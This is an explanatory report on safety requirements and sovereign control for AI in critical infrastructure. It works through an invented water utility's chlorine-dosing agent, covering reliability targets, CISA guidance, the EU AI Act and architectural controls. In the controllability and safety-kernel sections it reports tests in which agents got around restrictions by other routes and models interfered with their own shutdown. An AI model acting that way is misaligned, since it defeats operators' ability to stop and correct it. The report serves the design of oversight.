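# Safety Requirements for High-Stakes AI Deployments and the Debate over Sovereign and Local Control

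## What a high-stakes AI deployment is, and who controls its parts

A high-stakes AI deployment is the use of an AI system where its failure could seriously harm people or interrupt an essential service. Examples include AI used in water and power supply, hospitals, banks and armed forces. People disagree about what requirements such a system must meet before anyone relies on it, and at least as much about who should enforce them. Some trust controls built outside the AI model, while others trust the company that makes the model, a domestic or in-house authority, or a mix of suppliers that can replace one another. Many people hold more than one of these views, which is possible because the views partly answer different questions.

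In this report, the operator (the "deployer" in EU law) is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for the service, such as a utility or a hospital. The vendor is the company that develops or supplies the AI model.

### Advising, acting with approval, acting alone

A deployment's danger depends heavily on what happens to the system's output. An advising system gives a person a recommendation, and the person does the work. A system acting with approval prepares an action, which software carries out once a person agrees. A system acting alone doesn't wait for approval, though someone may be watching and able to step in.

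Water treatment has examples of all three. In Wilmington, Delaware, laboratory tests for bacteria take one to three days, so plant staff long added extra disinfectant as a precaution. A predictive model now sends them eight dosing recommendations a day, which they accept or decline. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, by two engineers at the firm Jacobs, describes this case and another in Pima County, Arizona, where staff follow the recommendations nearly 100% of the time. Staff there can still reject a recommendation, but they do so so rarely that the model's advice is close to control.

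*AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes a design for Jordan's water network in which an AI agent acts with approval. The agent can call functions that close a valve or change a pump's speed, but a person must approve critical functions. The design starts with alerts, moves on to recommendations that need approval, and ends with autonomous control under human oversight. Commercial products already reach that last stage. For example, RLTune adjusts chemical dosing continuously while staff keep manual control, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* (2026) announces a more cautious approach in a 24-month study of wastewater disinfection. The model will first run in "shadow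 mode", computing doses that nobody applies, and only then control the dosing under supervision.

The AI systems in use in plants are mostly predictive models trained on plant data. Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and switches. The agencies' guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is voluntary.

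### One chlorine dose, from sensor to pump

The running example is an invented water utility that serves a town of 60,000 people in an EU member state. The utility rents an LLM from an American vendor, which runs the model in an American company's data centre in the utility's country. An agent, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in several steps, proposes chlorine doses. An engineer on duty must approve each dose.

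Chlorine controls microbes, so too little leaves people exposed to infection. Chlorine well above the limit can irritate the eyes and nose and cause stomach discomfort and anaemia, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Disinfectant Residual Monitoring*. The US federal limit, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024), is 4.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/L), and the utility has adopted the same limit.

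One afternoon a sensor in the outlet pipe measures 0.4 mg/L of remaining chlorine, below the utility's target of 0.8. The reading goes to a programmable controller, the small industrial computer that regulates the dosing pump, then to the supervisory system that plant staff watch. Connecting software copies the reading, water flow and temperature out of the plant network. CISA and its partners prefer that the plant send data out this way, without giving anything outside standing access to the equipment.

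The connecting software then builds a prompt for the model, including extracts from the operating manual. The model returns a proposal, in a fixed format, to raise the dose from 1.5 to 1.9 mg/L for two hours. The connecting software checks the proposal, the engineer approves it, and the controller speeds up the pump. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) uses a similar prompt for a water-treatment system, listing alarm thresholds, the devices the model may use and the actions it may not take.

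In the example, the ordinary controller, not the model, always drives the pump. *WaterAdmin* (2026) uses a similar split because an LLM may generate actions that are physically infeasible or that violate operating constraints. In that design, the LLM sets targets, such as forecasts of water demand, and a separate optimiser controls the pumps and valves.

Five parts of this chain have different masters.

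The vendor controls the model, which it trained and can change or retire without asking the utility. A cloud company controls the hosting and can cut off the service even if the vendor wants it to continue.

The utility owns the connecting software and decides what data leaves the plant and which proposals reach the engineer. How much control this gives it depends on the software's design. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a design for regulated institutions in which the agent's logic does not depend on a single model provider and the institution's roles and permissions are not defined in prompts alone.

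The utility also owns the physical protection, though regulators often set the minimum. The New Jersey Administrative Code requires an electrical connection between each chemical feeder and the well or service pump, so that dosing can stop when the water stops, and a valve that keeps chemicals from siphoning into the supply. The New Hampshire Administrative Code's *Safety Criteria for Chemical Additive(s) Proposal* requires at least two separate methods of preventing an overfeed wherever a plant adds a chemical continuously. A wired cut-off works the same way whether a person, a timer or an LLM chose the dose. These protections belong to the field of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment and software working correctly, which the standard IEC 61508 covers.

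The fifth part is the law, which leaves the utility's position unclear. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excluded tools used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, but kept any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A dosing agent could fall under either the exclusion or the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page counts an AI pressure sensor in a water system as high-risk, but not a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, because "existing safety systems remain independently operational". By that reasoning, good cut-offs around the chlorine pump might take the agent out of the high-risk class. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines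 add another condition: the state must have designated the operator a "critical entity", so the same agent at an undesignated utility would fall outside this category. The duties start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

A utility that had to defend its agent would need something like a safety case, whatever the agent's legal class. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

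### Alignment, vendor safeguards and architectural control

Alignment means training a model so that it tends to behave as intended. The result is stored in the model's numerical parameters (the "weights"). In the example, alignment is why the model, given an implausible reading of 0.04 mg/L, is more likely to ask for a second measurement than to propose a huge dose. The vendor did this training before the utility signed a contract. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that a learned preference for safe behaviour does not guarantee that a system will stop when ordered to. In their tests, agents often acknowledged a restriction and then kept working towards the forbidden goal by another route.

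Vendor safeguards are the protections a vendor adds around its model, such as filters, usage monitoring and account bans. In the example, they sit in the vendor's service, between the model and the utility's connecting software. They could stop a stranger who asks for help poisoning a reservoir. They are much less useful against a wrong dose, because a general filter has no data on the town's pipes, and 1.9 and 19 mg/L both look like ordinary text. They also make the utility dependent on the vendor, since a false alarm in the vendor's monitoring could get the utility's account suspended.

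Architectural control means that components outside the model enforce limits regardless of what the model outputs. The utility's connecting software rejects any dose below 1.0 or above 2.5 mg/L, and the controller repeats the check. Water that arrives without chlorine gets it only from the pump, so a working cap of 2.5 mg/L keeps it under the 4.0 limit. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) places such checks where the agent's software dispatches an action, because the software can still inspect the action before it takes effect. The rule must also be definite enough for a program to apply, such as "nothing above 2.5" rather than "dose sensibly". The cap does not improve the model's judgement. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that, under its own design, consistently poor but authorised actions still pass.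 For example, an agent that proposed 2.4 mg/L every day would waste chlorine and annoy residents but pass both checks.

The utility must also decide what happens when the checking software breaks. A fail-closed design refuses an action whenever the component that must approve it is missing or broken, so no new proposal gets through. But the town still needs disinfected water, so stopping the pump would be dangerous. The controller therefore switches to a safe state, a condition the system can fall back to without causing harm. Here that is a preset dose proportional to the water flow, with no AI involved. CISA and its partners likewise ask for mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control.

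### What "sovereign" can refer to

Sovereign AI is AI for which a given state or institution controls the data, computers, models or rules. A government funding a national AI programme, or a supplier selling a "sovereign" product, may use the term to refer to where the data is stored, who owns the computers, who holds the model's weights, who operates the system, or whose law applies.

The hypothetical utility is sovereign in the first sense but hardly in the others. Its data stays in the country, but the machines are American-owned and the vendor keeps the model weights. US law can still reach that data, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. CISA and its partners say more generally that a foreign supplier may have to follow its own government's directions even when they conflict with a customer's interests.

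Anyone with enough computing power can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. If the utility switches to such a model and installs it on its own servers, it owns the computers, holds a copy of the weights and operates the system, all under domestic law. But whoever released the model trained and aligned it. In another arrangement, a domestic firm operates the agent but runs it on foreign machines rented through a cloud service.

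Writers disagree about how many of these senses of sovereignty an institution needs to satisfy. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) assesses a deployment layer by layer and holds that a weakness at any layer limits control at every layer above it, so foreign hardware is a problem for everything that runs on it. In *Sovereign AI*, John Dickerson, chief executive of the software company Mozilla.ai, applies sovereignty to companies, communities and individuals as well as states. He argues that most companies will never make chips, but they can own the software above the hardware and keep a local or open-weight model as a fallback. Mozilla.ai makes tools for switching between models, so it has a stake in this argument. The two positions fit different threats. The first addresses threats such as a chip embargo, which does not stop a server that is already running, and the second addresses threats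 such as a vendor closing an account, which can happen in an afternoon.

### Where a limit sits, and who has authority over it

People debating safe AI often treat two questions as one: whether a limit works inside the model or outside it, and whether the vendor, the operator or a state has the authority to set, change and lift it. Li and colleagues focus on the first question, and acknowledge that stronger control also raises the problem of who may interrupt or override a system. The answers are independent, and the water utility can illustrate every combination.

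| | Vendor has the authority | Operator or state has the authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit inside the model** | The vendor trains its model to refuse dangerous doses. | The utility, or a state laboratory, retrains an open-weight model on local dosing rules. |
| **Limit outside the model** | The vendor's filter blocks an output, or the vendor suspends the account. | The utility's controller rejects doses above 2.5 mg/L, or a regulator requires a wired cut-off. |

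A utility that brings its model in-house gains authority over the model but loses an outside limit on it, because the vendor's filters and monitoring stay with the vendor. A utility that keeps the foreign model and puts a dose cap in its own controller has a firm limit under its own authority, but someone else can still withdraw the model.

The right-hand column also groups the regulator with the utility, though they can disagree. A regulator may forbid a dose that the utility considers safe, or order the agent switched off when the utility wants to keep it. It can also be easy to miss that the vendor may control enforcement outside the model. If the utility rented its checking software from the model's vendor, the cap would still sit outside the model, but a suspended account would disable both the software and the model. A fail-closed design would then block every proposal, and the town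 would depend on the controller's preset dose.

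## Safety requirements proposed for AI in critical settings

The water utility's cap of 2.5 mg/L protects the town only if it works when the agent proposes a much higher concentration. Engineers can use functional safety methods to calculate how reliable such a cap must be. The security agencies and legislators who have written requirements for AI have mostly listed good practices instead, without attaching numbers to them.

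### From a hazard to a reliability target

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets out a method for determining how much a risk must be reduced in its guidance on control systems. Engineers identify a hazard and the events that could cause it. They estimate how often it would occur and how much harm it would do, then compare this risk with the level they are willing to tolerate. The difference is the risk reduction they need, which they divide among separate protections. These may be electronic, mechanical or simple barriers such as a wall around a tank.

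The standard IEC 61508 sorts electronic protections into four safety integrity levels. For a "low-demand" protection, which a plant rarely needs, the level depends on how often it fails when needed. The bands in the table's middle column come from the instrument maker PR electronics. The last column, which is calculated and not part of the standard, gives the number of tests a protection must pass without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it reaches the bottom of its band.

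| Safety integrity level | How often the protection may fail when needed | Failure-free tests to show the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 30,000 |

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the agent issues 10,000 doses a year and two of them are hazardous, meaning they would take the water well above the 4.0 mg/L limit. Suppose also that one harmful event in 1,000 years is tolerable. The agent would issue 2,000 hazardous doses in that time, and only one could be allowed to reach the town. A separate protection may therefore fail on at most 1 in 2,000 hazardous doses, which puts it in level 3.

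Strictly, HSE counts a protection as low-demand only if the plant needs it no more than once a year. At two hazardous doses a year, the utility would have to use the standard's other scale, which counts dangerous failures per hour. One harmful event in 1,000 years is about 1.1 per 10 million hours, which is just inside level 2. The labels from the two scales describe nearly the same device. A cut-off that breaks once in 1,000 years, and that staff test every year, stays broken for six months on average before anyone finds out, so it is out of order 1/2,000 of the time. The rest of the example uses the low-demand scale because it counts in doses.

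The tolerable rate of harmful events is a judgement about how much harm people should accept, so it cannot be calculated. One event in 1,000 years sounds rare for a single town, but if 1,000 towns each had that rate, there would be one harmful event a year among them on average.

### How many tests it takes

If a protection fails on a fraction *p* of hazardous doses, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The utility wants enough tests that a protection failing on more than 1 in 2,000 hazardous doses would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. That takes 5,990 tests, or approximately 3/*p*. A test rig that fed the cap a hazardous dose every ten minutes would finish in six weeks.

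A cap that only just met the target would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 57,000. One failure during testing would raise the required number of tests to about 9,500. The test therefore favours protections that are far better than they need to be, which in practice are simple ones. HSE likewise advises engineers to prefer simple technology to complex.

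Without a separate protection, the model itself would have to meet the target. In 1,000 years it would issue 10 million doses and could get only one dangerously wrong, so its error rate could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Showing that the model meets this limit would take about 30 million tests without a failure. At one test a second, that would take almost a year, though the utility could shorten the time by testing many copies of the model at once.

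The main obstacle is finding realistic test cases, not running so many tests. The plant makes 10,000 real dosing decisions a year, so 30 million test cases would require 3,000 years of records. Testers would have to invent nearly all of them, and nobody could be sure that the invented cases resembled the rare conditions in which the model fails.

HSE's conventions rule out the claim on other grounds. If a control system was not developed as safety-related, engineers may claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or roughly 11 years. The model alone would need a rate almost 100 times lower. HSE does allow systems like the agent as ordinary equipment whose failures put extra demands on the protections. Engineers must then know how often the system fails and keep it separate from those protections.

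### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation treats failures as independent, which is often wrong. Suppose the utility relies on two checks, one in the connecting software and one in the controller, and each misses 1 hazardous dose in 100. If they fail independently, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both miss about 1 in 1,000, and the utility no longer meets its target of 1 in 2,000. One engineer might have typed the same wrong limit into both, or both might rely on one faulty flow meter. HSE therefore asks for protections that differ in technology, manufacturer or software, and for attention to any power supplies and maintenance staff they share.

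Test results can also share a cause. A million prompts that differ only in the water temperature may all pass or fail for the same reason, so the utility learns much less from them than it would from a million independent tests.

The tests must also resemble real use. A test that sends the cap only correctly formatted doses of 9 mg/L does not show how the cap handles a dose in the wrong unit or two proposals at once.

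The model must also stay the same. If the vendor replaces it with a version that issues 20 hazardous doses a year instead of two, the same cap lets through one harmful dose a century. To get back to one in 1,000 years, the protection could fail on only 1 hazardous dose in 20,000, which is level 4 and takes about 60,000 tests.

Even the figure of two a year needs evidence. If it came from observing the agent for only one year, the true average could be as high as six a year, and a careful utility would design for that rate.

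The example does not count the engineer's approval of each dose as a protection, because an engineer who has come to approve everything adds none. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. With the typical figure, the engineer would catch nine in ten hazardous doses, and the cap could fail on 1 in 200 of the rest, which would need only about 600 tests. But HSE's figures are for operators with good alarms, clear instructions and training. The utility's engineer gets no alarm and sees 27 ordinary-looking proposals a day, with a hazardous one about every six months.

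Too little chlorine is a separate hazard and needs its own calculation. HSE calls stopping an overdose a passive action because cutting the power to the pump is enough. Preventing an underdose is active because the pump must keep running at its preset dose, which requires electricity, a working pump and a supply of chlorine. The cut-off makes an overdose very unlikely, but it can make an underdose more likely if it trips too easily.

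### What nine security agencies recommend

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and eight partner agencies also use "safety" to mean functional safety. They write that humans remain responsible for it, and they recommend practices rather than set a tolerable rate of harm.

They want an operator to justify using AI at all by first checking whether an established technology would do the job. The NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency and one of the nine, said more firmly in its own announcement that operators should integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. For the water utility, the established technology is a conventional controller that raises the dose when the chlorine reading falls. If that controller would keep chlorine at 0.8 mg/L, the case for an LLM is weak.

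The agencies illustrate such a justification with a hypothetical AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. One of the matching safety and security requirements is that erroneous alarms be "rare", which the agencies don't quantify. The stakes in this example are low, since the risk they list is that someone replaces equipment too early. An operator who used the same format for chlorine dosing could measure whether the AI had paid for itself but not whether it was safe enough.

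A requirement that false alarms be "rare" needs a number, because dangerous events are also rare. The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. If the utility installed a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of doses, staff would get about 100 false alarms a year and at most two real ones. After fifty false alarms in a row, many people would dismiss the next one without checking it.

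The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They cite safety and delay, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice. They do not propose a ban, so a product that continuously adjusts chemical dosing, like the one already on sale for water plants, fits poorly with the advice but doesn't break any rule.

The agencies prefer sending data out of the plant to giving the AI system a standing connection into the plant network, because an attacker who took over the system could use that connection to get in. They suggest one-way transfers through a buffer that staff can audit. This suits a system that only advises, but the water utility's agent is a harder case because each approved dose has to reach the controller. The engineer could type in each dose by hand, 27 times a day, or the utility could open a narrow channel that carries only a number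 between 1.0 and 2.5.

Operators should also set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control. The agencies suggest no values, and suitable values would depend on the plant. The water utility might switch to its preset dose after the software has rejected three proposals in a day, or whenever a laboratory measurement differs from the sensor by more than 0.2 mg/L. Returning to older methods requires people who still know them. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, and recommend training them to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

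Logs should record the AI system's inputs and outputs, with the time of each, under an identity distinct from that of any person or other machine. After an overdose, for example, investigators could tell whether the AI system proposed the dose of 2.4 mg/L or an engineer typed it.

Equipment makers increasingly build AI into their products, some of which need an internet connection to work. The agencies therefore advise operators to negotiate contracts that state when AI features can be disabled and leave the choice to the operator. They also want vendors to warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice, and suggest that operators ask whether the product can run without the vendor's cloud. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* calls for a stop command to also cancel any tasks the agent has pending. Otherwise, if an engineer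 switches the agent off at three o'clock, a pump that began a two-hour dose increase at half past two on the agent's instruction could keep dosing the town's water at the higher rate until half past four.

All of this is voluntary, and the agencies doubt that AI fits the existing system of safety certification. They write that AI systems may not meet the rigorous standards of critical infrastructure, and that current international AI standards mostly address office computing, not plant equipment. They also leave open whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for such settings. LLMs pose a particular difficulty because their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a safe dose one time and a different dose the next. According to HSE, IEC 61508 is already more demanding for components whose behaviour is not well defined. An operator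 could follow every recommendation in the guidance and still be unable to claim a safety integrity level for the model.

### What EU law will require, and when

Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act contain the technical requirements for high-risk AI, and unlike the agencies' guidance they will be binding. Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The target of 1 in 2,000 would be one such threshold. But the Act sets no threshold of its own, so a provider could choose 1 in 20 and call the remaining risk acceptable without breaching any numerical limit.

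Article 10 requires data to be relevant, representative and suited to the place where the system will work. This is hard to meet for an agent built on a rented LLM, because only the vendor has the training data, and little of it is likely to describe the town's pipes. Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Article 12 requires automatic logs. Under Article 13, the provider must give the operator instructions that include the system's accuracy and known limits.

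The Act and the agencies differ on human oversight. The agencies prefer a person in the loop before AI changes anything in a plant. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to understand the system, override it and stop it in a safe state, and the degree of oversight required depends on the risk and the system's autonomy. A dosing agent that acted alone while an engineer watched could satisfy Article 14 and still go against the agencies' advice. Article 14 addresses the weakness of human approval by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system.

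Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, but it does not mention independence between protections, which the functional safety calculation depends on.

None of these seven articles applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them days before. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product safety law. Most other duties on providers and operators of high-risk systems start on the same dates. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so companies would have had to comply without knowing how.

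Some duties already apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay leaves most of the Act's transparency rules in place. Operators must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they no longer have to ensure a particular level. National market surveillance authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement can start in practice only where a country has set up its authority. For the water utility, these duties amount to some staff training and don't yet limit how often the agent may be wrong.

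The postponement may last much longer for systems already in use. If the utility starts using its agent in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the agent's design changes significantly. If a system is intended for a public authority, which may include a municipal utility, the provider and operator must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption extends to other units of the same type and model, so a supplier that sold one agent before the deadline could keep selling the unchanged design afterwards. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not mention a vendor replacing the model behind an agent, which in the example could multiply the hazardous doses by ten.

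The Omnibus's exclusion for performance tools depends on the provider's stated purpose, so a supplier could describe the dosing agent as a way to save chlorine. That alone would not take the agent out of the high-risk class, but it would shift the argument from the agent's purpose to the consequences of its failure, which the hazard calculation covers.

### Failures that many operators share

The methods described so far apply to one plant at a time. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) consider infrastructure as a whole. They argue that critical services are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to protect them, and compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with.

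The utility's calculation leaves out two of their concerns. The first is circular dependence, because AI helps to run power and water systems, while the data centres that run AI need power and water. The second is concentration, since a handful of companies supply the technology. A target of one harmful event per utility in 1,000 years can describe two very different futures with the same average accident rate. If 1,000 utilities fail independently, about one of them has an accident each year, and its neighbours can send help. If they all rent the same model and share its fatal flaw, there may be 999 years without an accident and then 1,000 accidents in the same week.

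Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI, to make sure a failure in one component does not spread through the whole system. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* reports that no widely adopted approach exists for assessing how AI affects the resilience of essential services. RAND Europe researchers are developing one with the UK's AI Security Institute, using detailed evidence from the energy and water sectors. They plan to measure how much operators use AI, where weaknesses come from and how well operators have prepared for them.

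Pendleton and colleagues also disagree, in effect, with the EU's timetable. They want protective measures now, before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They also expect AI to displace staff, leaving fewer people able to step in. The EU's legislators judged that imposing duties before the standards were ready would raise costs without good reason. Both concerns are reasonable, but the EU's exemption for existing systems makes the delay riskier. It gives suppliers a reason to install systems before December 2027 and then avoid changing their design, and the Carnegie paper predicts that such systems will be the hardest to fix later.

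### The requirements side by side

Most of the tests below are suggestions for a plant like the water utility, not procedures that any of these bodies prescribes.

| Requirement | What it demands | Failure it addresses | How to test it | Disagreement or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability target | Name the hazard, set a tolerable rate and assign the reduction to protections | A protection too weak for the danger | Feed it hazardous doses: about 6,000 without a failure in the example | Neither CISA and its partners nor the EU AI Act sets a rate |
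| Independent protections | Avoid shared sensors, software, power and staff errors | One fault that disables several protections | Disable each shared part in turn and see what still works | HSE asks for independence; Article 15 offers backups as an option |
| Reason to use AI | Compare AI with established technology | Risk taken on for little benefit | Run both on the same plant records | The agencies ask for this; Articles 9 to 15 do not |
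| Human oversight | Have a person approve actions, or at least be able to stop them | A wrong action that nobody notices in time | Mix known bad proposals into a simulated shift and count the approvals | The agencies prefer approval; Article 14 accepts supervision |
| Outbound data only | Give the AI system no standing access to the plant network | An attacker entering through the AI system | Hire testers to attempt a break-in | The agencies do not spell out how an approved dose should get back in |
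| Return to non-AI control | Set thresholds for switching to conventional or manual operation | Outages, gradual loss of accuracy, bad output | Disconnect the agent and time the switch | The agencies and the Act give no threshold values |
| Stopping and disabling | Let the operator switch AI off, including pending tasks | An action that continues after the stop | Stop the agent halfway through a dose increase | The agencies rely on contracts, Article 14 on design |
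| Logs | Record times, inputs, outputs and who or what acted | An accident that nobody can explain | Reconstruct a past dose from the log alone | Broad agreement |
| Suitable data and accuracy | Use data that fits the setting and state the system's accuracy | A model that does not suit the local plant | Compare its proposals with plant records it has not seen | The Act sets no minimum accuracy |
| Retesting after changes | Check the system again when the model or plant changes | A new version with more hazardous errors | Run the same test set on every version | The agencies want continuous checks; for older systems, EU duties depend on a "significant" design change |
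| Shared failures | Find out which operators depend on the same suppliers | Many services failing at once | Hold a joint exercise in which one vendor goes offline | RAND Europe finds no widely adopted method |

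## The case for enforcing limits outside the model

Stop commands, dose caps and a return to conventional control all need some component that works even when the model does not comply. Supporters of architectural control want safety to depend mainly on such components. They argue that a separate component can limit what a model is able to do, whereas training changes its tendencies. The utility's cap of 2.5 mg/L is one such component.

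### Stopping a system that usually behaves

Li and colleagues want AI systems to be controllable. A controllable system can be halted, overridden, redirected or restricted while it runs, and works normally when nobody intervenes. They distinguish controllability from alignment because it matters when the system's default behaviour is unsafe or when people disagree about that behaviour. They divide controllability into five requirements, and the last column of the table applies these to the water utility.

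| Requirement | Meaning | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Higher-priority orders override the task | The engineer's order "no increases until Friday" outranks the agent's target of 0.8 mg/L |
| Interruptibility | A stop order halts the work in time, including work the agent has passed to tools or other agents | Stopping the agent also cancels a dose increase that is under way |
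| Runtime enforceability | Limits bind during operation, beyond what training encourages | Software rejects 9 mg/L whatever reasons the model gives |
| Persistence | A restriction survives long tasks, new messages and later changes to the system | The order still holds after the agent restarts on Wednesday night |
| Auditability | Records let people inspect control decisions and trace who made them | The log shows who gave the order and which proposals it stopped |

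This camp distrusts orders given in conversation because they may not persist. If the engineer types "no increases until Friday" into the agent's chat, the order is one more piece of text that the model may or may not follow. Entering it as a setting in the checking software would enforce it either way. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) makes the same point about safety rules in a prompt, which reach the model in the same input as the untrusted data they are meant to control.

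Li and colleagues argue that people most need to stop a system when its training has turned out to be inadequate. This is their reply to the objection that failures of control are only unfinished alignment, and that better training will eventually make models defer to people reliably. They also dispute the claim that filters and monitors already provide control, because most filters judge one message or action at a time and so miss the alternative routes that agents took in the tests.

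The paper's evidence for the problem is stronger than its evidence for the remedy. The 900 test tasks concerned computer security, and the paper acknowledges that they do not cover critical infrastructure. The tests compared a plain agent with versions that had add-on safety skills, which reduced failures only slightly. No version had the full control layer that the paper proposes and describes as a design target.

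The test arithmetic offers a separate argument, since the cap needs about 6,000 failure-free tests and the model alone would need about 30 million.

### Three older designs

Since the 1970s, computer security has used a version of this idea called a reference monitor, which James Anderson described in 1972. It is a component that allows or refuses each request to use something protected, such as a file or a device. Every request must pass through it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to analyse. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the concept to AI agents and points out that a monitor covers every request only if the agent has no other way to act. According to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), the concept specifies where enforcement must happen, but not which approvals or evidence an AI system's action should require.

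Industrial plants have safety instrumented systems, which measure a dangerous quantity and act when it goes out of range. MTL Instruments Group (2002) describes them as independent of normal process control. Waterworks have similar equipment. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre mentions special circuits that shut off the water output when chlorine leaves its agreed range. Because these systems respond to the state of the plant rather than to requests, they can also catch faults that no one commanded, such as a jammed pump.

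Limits that rely on a sensor may react late, however. Suppose a town uses 9,000 cubic metres of water a day, and water takes 30 minutes to travel from the chlorine pump to the outlet sensor. If the pump starts to overdose, the pipe will hold nearly 190 cubic metres of overchlorinated water before the sensor detects it, and the plant will have to flush that water out. A cap on the requested dose stops the same overdose before it begins, so the utility has reason to install both the cap and the sensor-based limit.

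The Simplex design pairs an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. The computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle using sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. A small piece of verified software lets the fast program rearrange a list but not add, change or delete items, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person does the fast sorting.

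With physical equipment, there is often no way to check that a command is correct. Simplex makes an easier check, whether the plant would stay within safe margins if the command took effect. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise, Sha writes, "we give it the benefit of doubt". His example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on that of the older 747, can handle. The fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft whose safety controller performs one predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

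*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends Simplex to systems built on large general-purpose AI models, and describes the result as a separation of capability from authority. The AI supplies the capability, but it may affect the equipment only while a monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. The monitor can reject or modify a single command, as the water utility's cap does, or it can transfer control to the simple controller, as happens when the utility's system switches to the preset dose after repeated rejections.

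Simplex shifts the focus of verification to the simple parts of the system. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works despite the faults they have planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that in the original design, a fault in the operating system could crash the simple controller or the monitor and remove the protection. The utility should therefore keep its preset dose in the programmable controller beside the pump, not on a server that also runs the agent.

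### One chlorine dose through four properties

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, turn these ideas into four properties that a control over an AI agent must have. Both work at ARYA Labs, which built the software they describe and released it as open source. They argue that whatever influences an agent can also affect a control inside the agent's own program, and they cite tests in which models interfered with their own shutdown even when told to allow it. They don't claim the properties are new, and they consider each one necessary but none sufficient. The proposal to raise the chlorine dose from 1.5 to 1.9 mg/L for two hours shows what the properties require.

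The control must run as a separate program. The agent may send it requests and read its answers, but must not be able to change its code, settings or stored data. The utility's existing design does not meet this requirement, because the same connecting software builds the model's prompts and checks its doses. The utility would have to split that software into one program that runs the agent and an approval program that holds the limits of 1.0 and 2.5 and checks the dose of 1.9 against them.

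The approval program must also be on the only path to the action. The controller accepts a new dose only from the approval program, and the agent's program has no connection to the controller. According to Dobrin and Chmiel, several competing products lack this property because the check runs only when the agent's own software calls it. No supplier can guarantee the property permanently, since it depends on how the plant is wired. An engineer who later connects a new reporting tool to the controller could create a second path without changing the approval program.

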